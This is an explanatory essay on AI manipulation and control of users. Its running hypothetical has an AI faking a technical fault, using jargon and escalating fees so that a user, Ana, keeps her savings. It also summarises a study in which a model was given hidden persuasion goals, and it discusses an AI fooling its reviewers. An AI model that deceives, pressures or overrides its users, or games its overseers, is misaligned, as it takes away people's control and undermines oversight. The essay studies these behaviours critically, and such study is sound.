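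### Using good reasoning for someone else's ends

In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2023), Parmer argues that a nudge can work through good thinking, although many people assume that nudges are manipulative because they exploit flaws in people's thinking. He describes nudges in terms of heuristics, simple rules for deciding based on only some of the available considerations. One such rule is to do nothing if there isn't enough information for an informed choice. On his analysis, a feature of the situation is a nudge if it makes it possible for a person to use a rule she is disposed to use. The feature nudges her if the situation triggers the rule, and her action is nudged if she then follows the rule. She may still set the rule aside when she sees a better way to decide.

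Many of these rules are sensible, so a person can reason well while someone nudges her. This creates a different danger, because the person designing the nudge can rely on her good reasoning to lead her where they want.

Suppose Ana never puts money into anything she doesn't understand. The AI wants her to keep her savings, so it summarises a venture she is considering in dense, accurate jargon. She can't follow the summary, so she follows her rule and doesn't invest. The AI hasn't bypassed her reason, she has no false beliefs, and her caution suits what she knows. But the AI chose the jargon so that her sensible rule would produce the result it wanted. This would be manipulation on Klenk's account, but might not be on Noggle's.

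The designer's ends need not be selfish. In one of Parmer's examples, a technology firm's "Wellness Guru" puts bowls of fruit at the cafeteria entrance and cookies at the far end, below waist height. He believes healthier food will make the staff happier and more productive. The staff may well want to be happier, but they share their employer's goal of productivity only up to a point.

Defenders of nudges reply that some steering is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at eye level, and the AI has to list something first on Ana's screen. In response, the encyclopedia describes a man on his way to a job interview in a packed underground train. He can't help bumping into people, so he takes the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes, which he could have avoided. Likewise, the AI has to put Ana's options in some order, but it could list them alphabetically.

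### Could the AI announce it?

A simple check is whether the AI could announce an influence and still use it. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein proposed a version of this check for governments, which should not adopt a policy they could not or would not defend to their own citizens. They borrowed the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a just society's principles must be ones it could acknowledge in public.

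The false fault fails the test because Ana would stop believing in it if the AI told her it had made the fault up to slow her down. The jargon also fails, because she would ask for a plain summary. The disclosed default passes because the AI has already announced it.

Checking whether influence would still work if the AI explained it is less reliable in some cases. The result can depend on whether the AI has to explain its general practice or each use of it. A company may tell its staff that it sometimes sends fake phishing emails to test them, but the exercise is useless if it labels each one. Staff who have agreed to the practice have little to complain about. A threat passes the check easily because it works only if the other person knows about it. The check can therefore reveal secrecy but not pressure, and open influence can still determine the outcome.

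*Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (Loewenstein et al., 2015) tested whether a nudge still works when people know about it. If it didn't, an AI would have to choose between being honest about its nudges and being effective. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that tells doctors which treatments someone would want if she became too ill to say, with one option already selected. The researchers told some participants about this default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still affected choices in both groups.

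In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues had laboratory participants decide how much real money to contribute to reducing carbon emissions. A default amount raised contributions. Telling participants that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both did not significantly change its effect. This doesn't prove that disclosure makes no difference, but it agrees with the earlier finding that people are about as susceptible to disclosed nudges as to hidden ones.

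Telling Ana about a default would give her the chance to object, but it might not give her much more control. If people who know about a default keep it as often as people who don't, they may agree with it, take it as expert advice, or not care enough to change it. The experiments can't easily separate these explanations, and only agreement would fully reassure someone who worries about autonomy. The experiments also don't show that other influences would still work once disclosed. For example, someone who learns that a technical fault is made up has no reason to wait for engineers to fix it.

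### Manipulation for Ana's own good

Suppose the AI uses the false fault and it works. Ana waits, the venture collapses on the second day, and she still has her 200,000. When she finds out what happened, does she have anything to complain about? An argument that she does might run as follows:

1. An AI that manipulates Ana steers her decision by some means other than showing her reasons.
2. To steer an adult's decision about her own affairs in this way is to treat her as something to operate, and not as someone free to choose her ends and how to pursue them.
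3. Treating her like that wrongs her, even if it does her good.
4. So manipulating Ana for her own good wrongs her.

The first premise fits most of the accounts above reasonably well, though Gorin's politician is an exception. The second draws on Claudia Mills, who writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so that a bad reason works as well as a good one if it moves the person. Renzo defends this premise even when the manipulator only wants to help someone reach her own goal. In his view, the manipulator still imposes on her the end of achieving that goal, whether or not she would choose to pursue it in that way.

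To support the third premise, the encyclopedia describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. Most people would probably forgive him but still think an honest way of helping would have been better. If so, something was wrong with the manipulation even though it was justified overall. Philosophers call this kind of wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. Few of them think manipulation is wrong overall whatever the stakes. For example, an interrogator may be justified in tricking a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is.

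Sarah Buss rejects the second premise. She argues that manipulation normally leaves the choice with its target, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Sophie Gibert objects instead that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On her view, the AI would wrong Ana by lying to her about her account and holding money she was entitled to move, and calling this manipulation would add nothing to the charge. Ana would have no similar complaint about the jargon unless she had a right to a clear summary.

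Welfarists, who judge actions by how well people's lives go, deny the third premise. In *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein explains that they oppose manipulation because it replaces the choices of people who probably know most about their own lives with those of outsiders who know less. On this view, a rule against manipulation is a useful rule of thumb. If an AI knew better than Ana, the main reason for the rule would disappear, and a trick that protected her savings would simply be good.

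Sunstein thinks that a manipulative act can be good. In his book *Manipulation*, he recalls that his father began to stumble on the tennis court and went into hospital for tests. The doctors found a brain tumour that would kill him in about a year, but Sunstein's mother told him that they had found nothing serious. Sunstein writes that he doesn't know whether she was wrong to lie.

Even a welfarist has reasons to keep the AI from tricking Ana, because a trick gives her no chance to correct its assumptions about what the gamble is worth to her. If the AI argues with her, she can reply that she has just inherited a house and can afford the loss, but she has no reason to mention the house if it tells her that the system is down.

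Faking faults also damages trust. Suppose real faults affect 1% of transfers and the AI fakes a fault on another 2%. Once Ana knows this, she should think any given notice has only a one in three chance of being genuine. She will start ringing the bank whenever she sees one, so the trick will stop working, and she will waste time on the real faults too. A welfarist might answer that a clever AI would never be found out. But then Ana would have to rely on its judgement about when to deceive her, with no way of learning that it had judged badly.

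The second premise doesn't clearly apply when Ana has given permission in advance. If she has told the AI to hide all investment adverts from her when she is low, or even to invent an excuse for delaying her, it is carrying out her plan. In the town's case, if the AI used accurate but misleading quotations from the council's minutes to frighten residents into keeping their flood defences, it could argue that it was protecting the outvoted minority. That is a stronger justification than Ana's own good, but the AI would also have corrupted the process by which the town is supposed to decide.

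### Can an AI manipulate without meaning to?

Several definitions refer to what the manipulator intends, and it is unclear whether an AI has intentions in the relevant sense. The encyclopedia gives the example of an algorithm that tries different layouts and notifications and keeps those that produce more purchases. It might settle on methods that would obviously be manipulative if a person had chosen them, even though nobody designed those methods and the algorithm may have no intentions.

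People can manipulate others without a conscious plan. This is one reason it is hard to accept the argument that the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone because manipulation requires intent. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who show her too little attention. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and it seems natural to say that this is the presents' purpose, though Joan doesn't consciously intend it.

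Klenk relies on function instead of intention. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers, which explains its design whatever any particular designer intended. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors, in a chapter that Jongepier and Klenk also summarise, suggest that people might speak as if machines manipulate, even if machines don't literally do so. Others trace the manipulation to developers who took too little care to prevent it.

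Suppose developers reward an AI whenever its users keep their savings, and it learns that one user, Ana, becomes cautious when it mentions her late mother. Engineers can check whether it mentions her mother more often when Ana is about to spend, and whether it would still do so if this had no effect on her. They could then work out what to change, even though there may never be a clear answer to whether the AI "means" to exploit her grief. For now, blame falls more naturally on the developers who chose the reward and didn't look at what it produced than on the AI.

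### Testing a model with 10,101 people

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to measure manipulation by one of the company's own models, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in one direction. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent information or deceive anyone.

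The finance experiment was a little like Ana's decision. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in their own currency, between a steady fund and a risky one. After the conversation they divided it again, and could then stake a small real bonus on their choice. In the other experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a cause, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The funds, charities and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

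The researchers had another AI check the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when the model was given only the goal. The table summarises the statistically significant effects on participants.

| Subject | AI compared with the cards | Effect of telling the AI to manipulate |
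|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions, and won more support for petitions | None |
| Finance | Both versions strengthened and reversed more opinions, and led more people to stake their bonus | It strengthened more opinions |
| Health | The version with only a goal strengthened fewer opinions | It reversed more opinions |

The model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but this usually did not change more minds. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while disparaging other groups and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were associated with more. These are only correlations, so the tactics may not have caused the difference. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when a conversation was already going badly. The researchers also did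 not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

The comparison with the cards does not isolate the effect of manipulation, because a conversation differs from a card in many ways and the model was also giving honest reasons. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. The 8.8% figure does not describe an ordinary assistant, since the model had a secret goal even in those conversations. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that seems harmless in one country may not be in another.

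The researchers separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs if it leads her to act against her interests. Under their definition, all manipulation involves process harm. The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. An AI that tricked Ana into keeping her savings would do process harm but probably not break that ban.

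### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The bailiffs film might pass that test, because Ana could really be ruined, but the guilt trip would not. The constitution also forbids white lies and false impressions created by selective framing, which covers the false fault and some one-sided arguments. Under its version of the publicity test, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

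OpenAI's Model Spec (December 2025) says that a model must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. An AI that wanted to save Ana from the venture might argue that it was pursuing her agenda, not its own. A separate rule against misleading users would still forbid the false fault. It is less clear whether the rules forbid a well-meant guilt trip that contains no falsehood.

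Anthropic's disclosure test has a similar weakness, because it depends on what the AI would be comfortable admitting. An AI that was sure it had rescued Ana might be happy to tell her how. A better test would be whether Ana would mind the tactic, and the AI can ask her beforehand about tactics it expects to use often.

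## Control through prediction and escalation

An AI could avoid manipulation altogether and still leave Ana with no say over her savings. Suppose it tells her only the truth, explains each step and uses only tactics she has said she doesn't mind, but knows her well enough to foresee how she will respond. It knows that a warning won't stop her, even with a two-day wait, but that adding a 20% fee will. So the AI warns her, makes her wait and announces the fee, and she gives up the venture. It would have set the fee at 30% if she had been more stubborn, or stopped at the warning if she had been less sure.

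This AI obeys the rule of using the least restrictive measure that works, and no single step looks very objectionable. Yet Ana ends up where she would have been if the AI had simply cancelled her transfer. The problem can be set out as an argument:

1. The AI can foresee how Ana will respond to each measure it could use.
2. However much she wants to invest, at least one of those measures would stop her.
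3. The AI always uses the mildest measure that will stop her.
4. So she will not invest, however much she wants to.
5. She controls whether she invests only if the outcome depends on what she wants.
6. So she does not control whether she invests, even if every measure is open and gentle.

### What the AI needs

Predicting Ana's choices does not by itself reduce her agency. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) suggests that an AI able to predict people's choices beyond some level, such as 30% accuracy, might be said to pre-empt their agency. But Ana's sister may know almost for certain what Ana will order in a restaurant, and Ana still chooses her own dinner.

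In *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong distinguishes knowing what influences a decision from steering it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a satellite warning of five incoming nuclear missiles and disobeyed orders by not passing it on. Armstrong imagines learning that Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge. That discovery would not make Petrov any less free, but it would be more troubling if somebody had served him porridge in order to produce the decision.

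The AI doesn't need foresight if it has time for several attempts. If each of five measures stops half of the people the earlier ones didn't, only about 3 in 100 get through all five. Foresight matters more when the AI may get only one attempt, as with a transfer that takes seconds.

The AI also needs a measure that will work. It has one if it can charge any fee it likes, but a large enough supply of mild measures could also provide one. Suppose it has 300 short, accurate messages about the venture, each with a 2% chance of changing the mind of someone determined to invest. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one would stop a given person is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. An AI that can predict which one will work needs to send only that one. In reality, someone who is unmoved by one message will probably be unmoved by similar ones, so the figure would be lower. Even so,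 good prediction can make a weak measure effective while keeping it just as gentle.

Finally, the AI must be aiming at a particular outcome. If it aimed only to inform Ana of the odds, it would stop once she knew them, however well it could predict her. This premise is the easiest for the AI's designers to make false, because they can do so without making the AI less capable.

One might reply that Ana still makes the decision, since she judges that the fee makes the venture no longer worth it. *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* defends a similar view, arguing that a person's decisions remain her own however well an AI can simulate her. If the AI showed Ana a proof that she was going to cancel, she could invest anyway and the proof would be wrong.

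Readers answered that the AI would have no reason to show her the proof. One pointed out that someone can determine an output if they can predict how it depends on the inputs, work backwards from the output they want and select the inputs. A cook boils water by putting a kettle on the stove, although she doesn't direct the heat through it. The essay's author replied that a person who is manipulated strongly enough is no longer really there to decide. That may be true of someone whose mind an AI has warped, but Ana is recognisably herself throughout. She makes a sensible decision about a fee, and the AI chose that fee because she would decide that way.

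### The $250 gift

Yudkowsky examined a similar case in "Free to Optimize" (2009). An AI forecasts that a man will earn $999,750 if left to himself. It wants him to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives him $250, and he earns the rest.

On one view, he earned 99.975% of the money, because he would have had only the $250 if he had stopped working after the AI gave it to him. On the opposing view, his work made no difference, because if he weren't going to work, the AI would have foreseen it and given him the whole million.

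The two views differ in what they hold fixed when asking what would have happened if he hadn't worked. One keeps the gift at $250, while the other lets it change with the forecast. Yudkowsky's dialogue links the second view to Newcomb's problem. In that puzzle, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it predicts that the player will take that box alone and leave a smaller sum behind. Players who leave the smaller sum reason as though the contents of the box depend on their choice, although the predictor has already filled it or left it empty.

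Yudkowsky compares this AI with one that gives everybody $1,000,000 and leaves them to earn what they can.

| The AI's gift | He works | He does nothing | Difference his work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250, whatever he does | $1,000,000 | $250 | $999,750 |
| Whatever brings him to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| $1,000,000, whatever he does | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

The flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the $250, but it arguably interferes less, because each dollar he earns makes him a dollar richer.

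On this view, the AI would again be controlling the outcome if it gave him the flat million because it wanted him to end up with exactly $1,999,750 and had foreseen that he would, even though he would receive the same gift and do the same work. The sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue finds it alarming that a person's freedom could depend on the details of how an AI reached its decision. A reader suggested looking instead at what the AI would have done if the man had worked more or less. This is better because outsiders can test how an AI behaves in different cases more easily than they can interpret its reasoning.

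Like the $250, the 20% fee that the AI picked for Ana was just enough. If a town charged a 20% fee on everyone's risky investments, more people would pay it, but whether Ana invested would depend on how much she wanted to. To judge the AI, one should let the fee vary with Ana's stubbornness, because the AI would adjust it that way.

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI could help people by improving the rules of their world and otherwise leaving them alone. The rules should be stable and simple enough for people to use for their own purposes. Gravity, for example, works the same way for everyone, so engineers can learn how it works and design aircraft accordingly. He says courts that follow precedent similarly let people sign contracts knowing how the law will treat them. He thinks modern law mostly fails this test because nobody can know all of it. In the comments, he suggested that one person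 should be able to read all of the law in a month.

One reader objected that an AI that wrote the rules could still foresee their effects, and would therefore still determine what people did. This is less of a problem when the same rule applies to many people. An AI choosing among 1,000 rules can produce at most 1,000 patterns of results, while ten people who each make one yes-or-no decision have 1,024 possible patterns. So the AI could not dictate the separate decisions of everyone in a town. But it could still stop them all with a single harsh general rule, such as a 300% fee on every venture.

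### Measuring control

Control can be measured by comparing people who, on reflection, want to invest with people who don't. "On reflection" here means that they know the odds and have thought about them. The measure is the gap between the shares of the two groups that end up investing:

control = P(invests | wants to) − P(invests | does not want to)

A gap of 100 percentage points means the outcome always follows the person's wishes, and a gap of zero means her wishes make no difference. The table gives illustrative figures for people like Ana.

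| What the AI does | Invest if they want to | Invest if they don't want to | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives one warning | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Overrides the choice | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Escalates until they give up | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The warning scores less than 100 because some people lose their nerve and others invest by mistake or under pressure. Escalation scores the same as override, even though the AI never blocks a transfer.

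In one respect, escalation is worse for Ana than a block. If the AI blocks her transfer, she knows who made the decision and can complain. If it finds the step that makes her give up, she may sincerely believe that she changed her mind. But someone with a reason the AI failed to foresee could get past an escalating AI, and couldn't get past one that blocks the transfer.

A reader of Armstrong's essay proposed a similar test for manipulation. If an AI helps someone choose shoes, and he ends up with blue ones whatever he wanted at the start, the AI is probably manipulating him. Another reader objected that a shop could have the same effect by truthfully saying it has only blue shoes in stock. So a low score shows that a person lacks control, but not that anyone took it from her. If Ana's venture has already stopped taking new money, she scores zero with or without the AI.

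*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds a similar idea into its definition of domination. One party dominates another if it has enough power over her information or circumstances that she chooses whatever it wants, whether or not the choice fits her own values. An escalating AI fits this definition well, even if it acts only to protect her savings.

Mitelut and colleagues define the preservation of agency differently, by the goals that remain open to a person in future. They give each goal g a score f(g), which reflects how much it would add to her long-term wellbeing and how able she is to achieve it. Her agency at time t is the sum of these scores:

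F_t = Σ f(g_i,t)

An AI that looked only at this total could destroy one goal and make up for it by improving another. To discourage that, they judge an action by a weighted sum of the scores afterwards:

K′ = Σ U_i × f(g_i,t+1)

The weight U_i is 1 if the goal's score has stayed the same or risen, and a penalty factor ζ_i if it has fallen. But the penalty has no effect when a goal disappears, because it multiplies a score of zero. Subtracting a fixed amount for each lost goal would avoid this.

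A bigger problem is that the definition can favour stopping Ana. Suppose the goals that depend on her savings, such as buying a house, score 6, and the venture scores 4. If she invests, she has a 10% chance of keeping both and a 90% chance of losing both, so her expected total is 1. If the AI stops her, she keeps 6. An AI that tried to keep the total high would therefore override her to protect her agency. The definition rightly counts the options she would lose if she were ruined, but it doesn't measure whether her decisions make any difference.

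### A power the AI never uses

If the AI happens to approve of most of Ana's investments, she might go for years without meeting any resistance. But she would still need its approval each time, and if its opinion changed, it could stop her from making an investment she still wanted to make.

Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy, equates freedom with not living under anyone's uncontrolled power. According to its leading contemporary defender, Philip Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

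1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference affects choices that the other is in a position to make.

Interference is "arbitrary" when the powerful party decides whether to interfere by its own judgement alone, and nothing forces that party to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. An AI that can escalate against Ana at will meets all three conditions.

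Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, explain that a free person's protection has to hold regardless of what she or the powerful party prefers. A nineteenth-century wife with a kindly husband might have done as she pleased, but only while he remained well disposed. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit compares this kind of power to a doorkeeper's. All the doors may be open, but a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will still has "standby" control over where a visitor goes.

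Pettit counts both bans and penalties as hindrances, because a penalty replaces the original option with a penalized one. He also counts misrepresenting an option, but not offering a reward that the person can refuse. A true warning doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. So an AI that could only speak honestly might not dominate Ana in Pettit's sense, even if it could always find the one message out of 300 that would stop her. Her control would still be close to zero. Republican accounts focus on masters, husbands and governments, none of whom could predict people this well.

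Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. He argues that making such an AI friendly, as many researchers hope to do, would not make people free, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Even if the AI consulted people and carried out their wishes, they would need some way to stop it when its reasons did not convince them. Citizens can overthrow a government, but the researchers who worry most about superintelligence expect that it could defeat attempts to limit its power.

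Sparrow considers building an AI that could never want to act against human interests, but doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence. A fixed idea of people's interests might also turn out to be wrong. He concludes that if research risks producing a superintelligence, concern for human freedom is a strong reason to stop it.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument would also give people a reason to want God not to exist, because God could interfere in human choices at will and nobody could remove God from power. Anyone who hopes there is a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck rejects the premise that people should want to be completely free.

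Luck asks readers to compare two futures in which luxury has corrupted humanity, and people decide to attack other civilisations to protect their way of life. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, so the attack goes ahead. In the other, the AI prevents it. Luck prefers the second future and concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, meaning as much as they can have while the AI can still interfere for the right reasons.

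Luck's example is persuasive, but it involves harm to others, as do Price and Vold's examples of welcome restrictions, so it doesn't support giving an AI power over Ana's own savings. Luck also compares the AI to parents, who may rightly have power over their children, though he accepts that adults differ from children in ways that matter. He isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would interfere only for the right reasons.

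Some philosophers reject the idea that an unused power takes away freedom. Moen describes a "pure negative" view, on which a person is free to do something as long as nobody prevents it. On that view, Ana loses no freedom while the AI leaves her alone. But she might still have to plan around what the AI could do. For example, she might hesitate to give up her job for the venture if the AI could decide to intervene a week later.

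### When a warning sounds like a threat

The AI's power also changes what its warnings mean. When a friend tells Ana she shouldn't invest, she learns what the friend thinks of the venture, but when the AI says the same thing, she may also wonder what it will do if she invests anyway.

Suppose the venture is still worth 500 to her on balance after she hears the forecast. She thinks that if she ignores the warning, there is a 30% chance the AI will restrict her other investments, which would cost her 2,000. The expected cost is 600, so she gives up the venture, even though the AI never mentioned a restriction and may never have considered one.

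This works like an ordinary threat, even though the AI has not proposed to make her worse off. London and Heidari recognise that coercion can be implicit, as when an older person accepts an unwanted monitoring system because she expects a relative to withdraw help if she refuses. Sparrow likewise expects people to pander to a superintelligence, much as pets try to please the owners who feed them.

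One way to separate the two effects is to ask whether Ana would have responded to the same forecast from an equally well-informed friend who had no power over her money. If not, she stopped because of the AI's power, not its reasons. The AI could promise to do nothing further, but she would still be relying on its goodwill if it could break that promise at will. A limit that it can't lift would reassure her more. It would also make the AI's strongest warnings more informative, as with regulators who can't ban products.

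### A published list and a stopping rule

The simplest limit is a fixed list of permitted steps. If the AI may use only a standard warning, a two-day wait and a 1% fee, a determined investor can get past all of them. Publishing the list also lets Ana plan, as Yudkowsky wanted. Luck quotes a definition of arbitrary power as power that isn't reliably constrained by rules or procedures that give the person subject to it some control. A list would keep the AI's power from being arbitrary in this sense only if the AI could not rewrite it.

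The list prevents the AI from using helpful measures that nobody thought to include. For example, the AI might know a former investor in the venture who would be willing to talk to Ana, but not be allowed to introduce them. The list also has to specify more than the kind of measure, because an entry that was just "a warning" would allow all 300 messages.

London and Heidari's conditions for justified paternalism offer a basis for a stopping rule, which limits how far the AI can go in any one case. As at Mill's bridge, the person must be ignorant of a relevant fact, and there must be no time to tell him. Whoever steps in must also know what he would choose if he were well informed, and must not impose burdens that outweigh the risks of the mistake. Once Ana understands the forecast, the ignorance condition is no longer met, so the AI loses this justification for going further unless it learns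 something new.

The table extends the earlier figures to show what happens to Ana's control as the AI goes on.

| What the AI has done so far | Invest if they want to | Invest if they don't want to | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 40% | 55 points |
| Given one warning | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Added a two-day wait | 85% | 4% | 81 points |
| Added a 20% fee | 40% | 1% | 39 points |
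| Raised the fee to 300% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The warning increases control because it mostly stops people who would not want to invest if they knew the odds. The wait adds very little, and the 20% fee mostly stops people who do want to invest. Where the AI should stop escalating also depends on the proportion of people who really want to invest. If three-quarters of the people who order such transfers really want them, the wait reduces the share who get what they want from 90% to about 88%, so the AI should stop after the warning.

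If the AI stops there, 70 out of 100 such people would invest after the warning, and with a 90% chance of total loss, about 63 of them would lose everything. An AI that escalated without limit would prevent all 63 losses, but it would also stop the seven people whose ventures would succeed. Anyone who supports the rule has to accept those losses to leave the decision with the people who bear them.

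The rule also needs to define what counts as a single decision. Otherwise, if Ana reduced her investment from 200,000 to 199,000, the AI could treat the change as a new decision and start again.

### No tuning, and someone to check

Armstrong's own remedy is for the AI to know how its actions will affect people's decisions but ignore that influence when choosing what to do. For example, a butler AI may know what each breakfast, or no breakfast, would lead Petrov to do, but it should choose what to serve as though it didn't know. Armstrong says it will be important to define exactly what this means, which is difficult.

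For Ana, the AI could choose the message that best helps her understand the odds, without considering which one would make her give up. If each of the 300 messages still has a 2% chance of changing a determined investor's mind, the chosen one will now stop only about 2 in 100 such investors, unless clearer messages are also more persuasive. The AI could still adapt its language to what she knows, because a warning she can't understand is useless. The drawback is that the AI would sometimes have to leave out a harmless sentence that it knows would save her.

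The rule is very hard to defend when the stakes are high enough. A reader of Armstrong's essay argued that an AI should influence Petrov if doing so prevents a nuclear war, and Armstrong agreed that saving the world is a clear exception. Another reader suggested that the butler could tell Petrov how breakfast affects his judgement and let him decide whether to resist the effect. This would also help Ana, but only as far as the AI could explain the effect in terms she understood.

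Ana can't tell from her own case whether the AI is following any of these rules, because she sees only one warning or one fee, not what the AI would have done if she had been more stubborn. An outside reviewer could look at many cases and estimate the control gap. Because the AI is software, the reviewer could also run it on copies of Ana's case in which she wants the venture more, which is impossible with a human adviser. If the fee rises each time until she gives up, the AI is escalating.

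A capable AI might recognise the test and behave better during it. It might also persuade the reviewer that its behaviour is harmless. A reader of Armstrong's essay similarly worried that an AI could manipulate people's ability to notice the alternatives they would need to compare. Review would also be expensive and would expose Ana's private affairs to a stranger.

These limits protect Ana better if people can change them without the AI's permission. Pettit makes a similar argument about states in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, holding that only an approach based on control ensures that individuals are not dominated. Ana could have the power to shorten the AI's list, end its role in her investments or replace the reviewer. The AI should not try to persuade her about these decisions, because her control over it could then become nominal. The drawback is that she might switch off the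 warnings the day before she needs them. If Sparrow is right that a superintelligence could defeat any human limit, these remedies would not work on one, so people would have to adopt them before an AI became that powerful.

### Fixing a vote

An AI needs much less influence to control the town's decision than to control every resident. Suppose 5,200 people plan to vote to remove the flood defences and 4,800 plan to vote to keep them. If 201 of the majority switch sides, the defences stay. The AI could send each of those 201 people one accurate message that it knew would persuade them, and leave the other 98% or so of voters alone. If it would have persuaded more voters had the majority been larger, it has determined the result just as much as if it had cancelled the vote.

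The same remedies apply, but with different drawbacks. The AI could publish one forecast for the whole town and leave the residents to argue about it. That would stop it from targeting the 201, but also from telling people on the lowest streets what a flood would do to their homes. It could avoid this by publishing every street's forecast to everyone. A stopping rule would let the vote stand once residents had seen the forecasts. If the majority still wanted the defences gone, 4,800 people would face a risk they had voted against, whereas Ana risks only her own money.

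If residents control the AI's rules, a majority could use that control against the minority, for example by forbidding the AI to warn people about floods. Ana doesn't have this problem. Thomas Simpson argues more generally that if the people are strong enough to control the state, they are also strong enough to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit reject his argument, but the town would still need some protections that a simple majority can't remove, such as everyone's right to see the forecasts.

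The residents might also want the AI to be able to save the defences in an extreme case. They could agree beforehand that it may block the demolition if independent engineers put the yearly chance of a deadly flood above a stated level. That would override the majority's vote, but the majority would know why they had lost, and could challenge the engineers' figures and campaign to change the rule. They could do none of this if the AI had quietly found the 201 voters it needed.

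## Effects on a person's own judgement over time

Measuring control by the gap between people who want to invest and people who don't takes what Ana wants as given, and leaves out how she came to want it and how well she can think it through. An AI could give her clear warnings and stop when it should in every decision for twenty years, and still leave her worse at making decisions than she was at the start. Similarly, a driver who has always followed satellite navigation is free to take any road, but may not be able to find the way home without it.

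### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that AI can improve people's choices while respecting their freedom to choose. He relies on "choice engines", which he defines in *Brave New World?* (2024) as tools, usually online, that use some information about a person and her preferences to recommend what to choose. For example, someone who wants a laptop that costs less than $1,200 and weighs less than three pounds gets a short list. An employer could similarly enrol each worker in the pension plan most likely to suit her, and let her switch.

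An engine is attractive because it can treat people differently. Sunstein cites evidence that calorie labels affect people with good self-control more than those who struggle with it, so the labels may mostly influence people who don't need help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same weakness, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. An engine with information about its users could leave people with good self-control alone and concentrate on those who struggle with it.

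His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Freedom of choice matters largely because people know their own situation and tastes better than outsiders do.
2. People still make mistakes when they lack information or when a bias distorts their judgement.
3. A choice engine can correct those mistakes for each person while keeping every option open.
4. So it can improve people's lives without giving up what makes freedom of choice valuable.

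A moderately paternalistic choice engine might add "are you sure?" questions and extra clicks, while a highly paternalistic one might forbid every plan except the one it recommends. Sunstein wants people to keep a high degree of freedom. He also warns that companies could use these engines to exploit their customers and that AI may itself be biased, and he calls for legal safeguards.

A choice engine for Ana would collect information on her age, spending and plans, and might then rank her options as good, better and best. The venture would be near the bottom, but she could still pick it.

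### Judgement that grows with use

Brendan McCord, in the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, replies that the greatest danger of choice engines is that they work. He thinks Sunstein has taken only half of Mill's argument. Mill said that people know their own circumstances best, but he also thought that choosing makes people better at choosing. In *On Liberty* he wrote that people use their powers of perception and judgement only when they make a choice, and that these powers, "like the muscular powers, are improved only by being used".

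McCord's first argument can be put like this:

1. People develop judgement by weighing up choices for themselves, and lose it if they stop.
2. The more often an engine is right, the more sensible it is to accept its recommendation without weighing anything up.
3. So a person with a very good engine will weigh up fewer and fewer of her choices.
4. So her judgement will weaken, even though every option stays open.
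5. The freedom to refuse a recommendation is worth little to someone who can't tell when to refuse.
6. So keeping every option open does not protect her freedom.

The loss also reinforces itself, an effect McCord calls a ratchet. As Ana's judgement weakens, the engine's advantage over her grows, and she has even more reason to defer.

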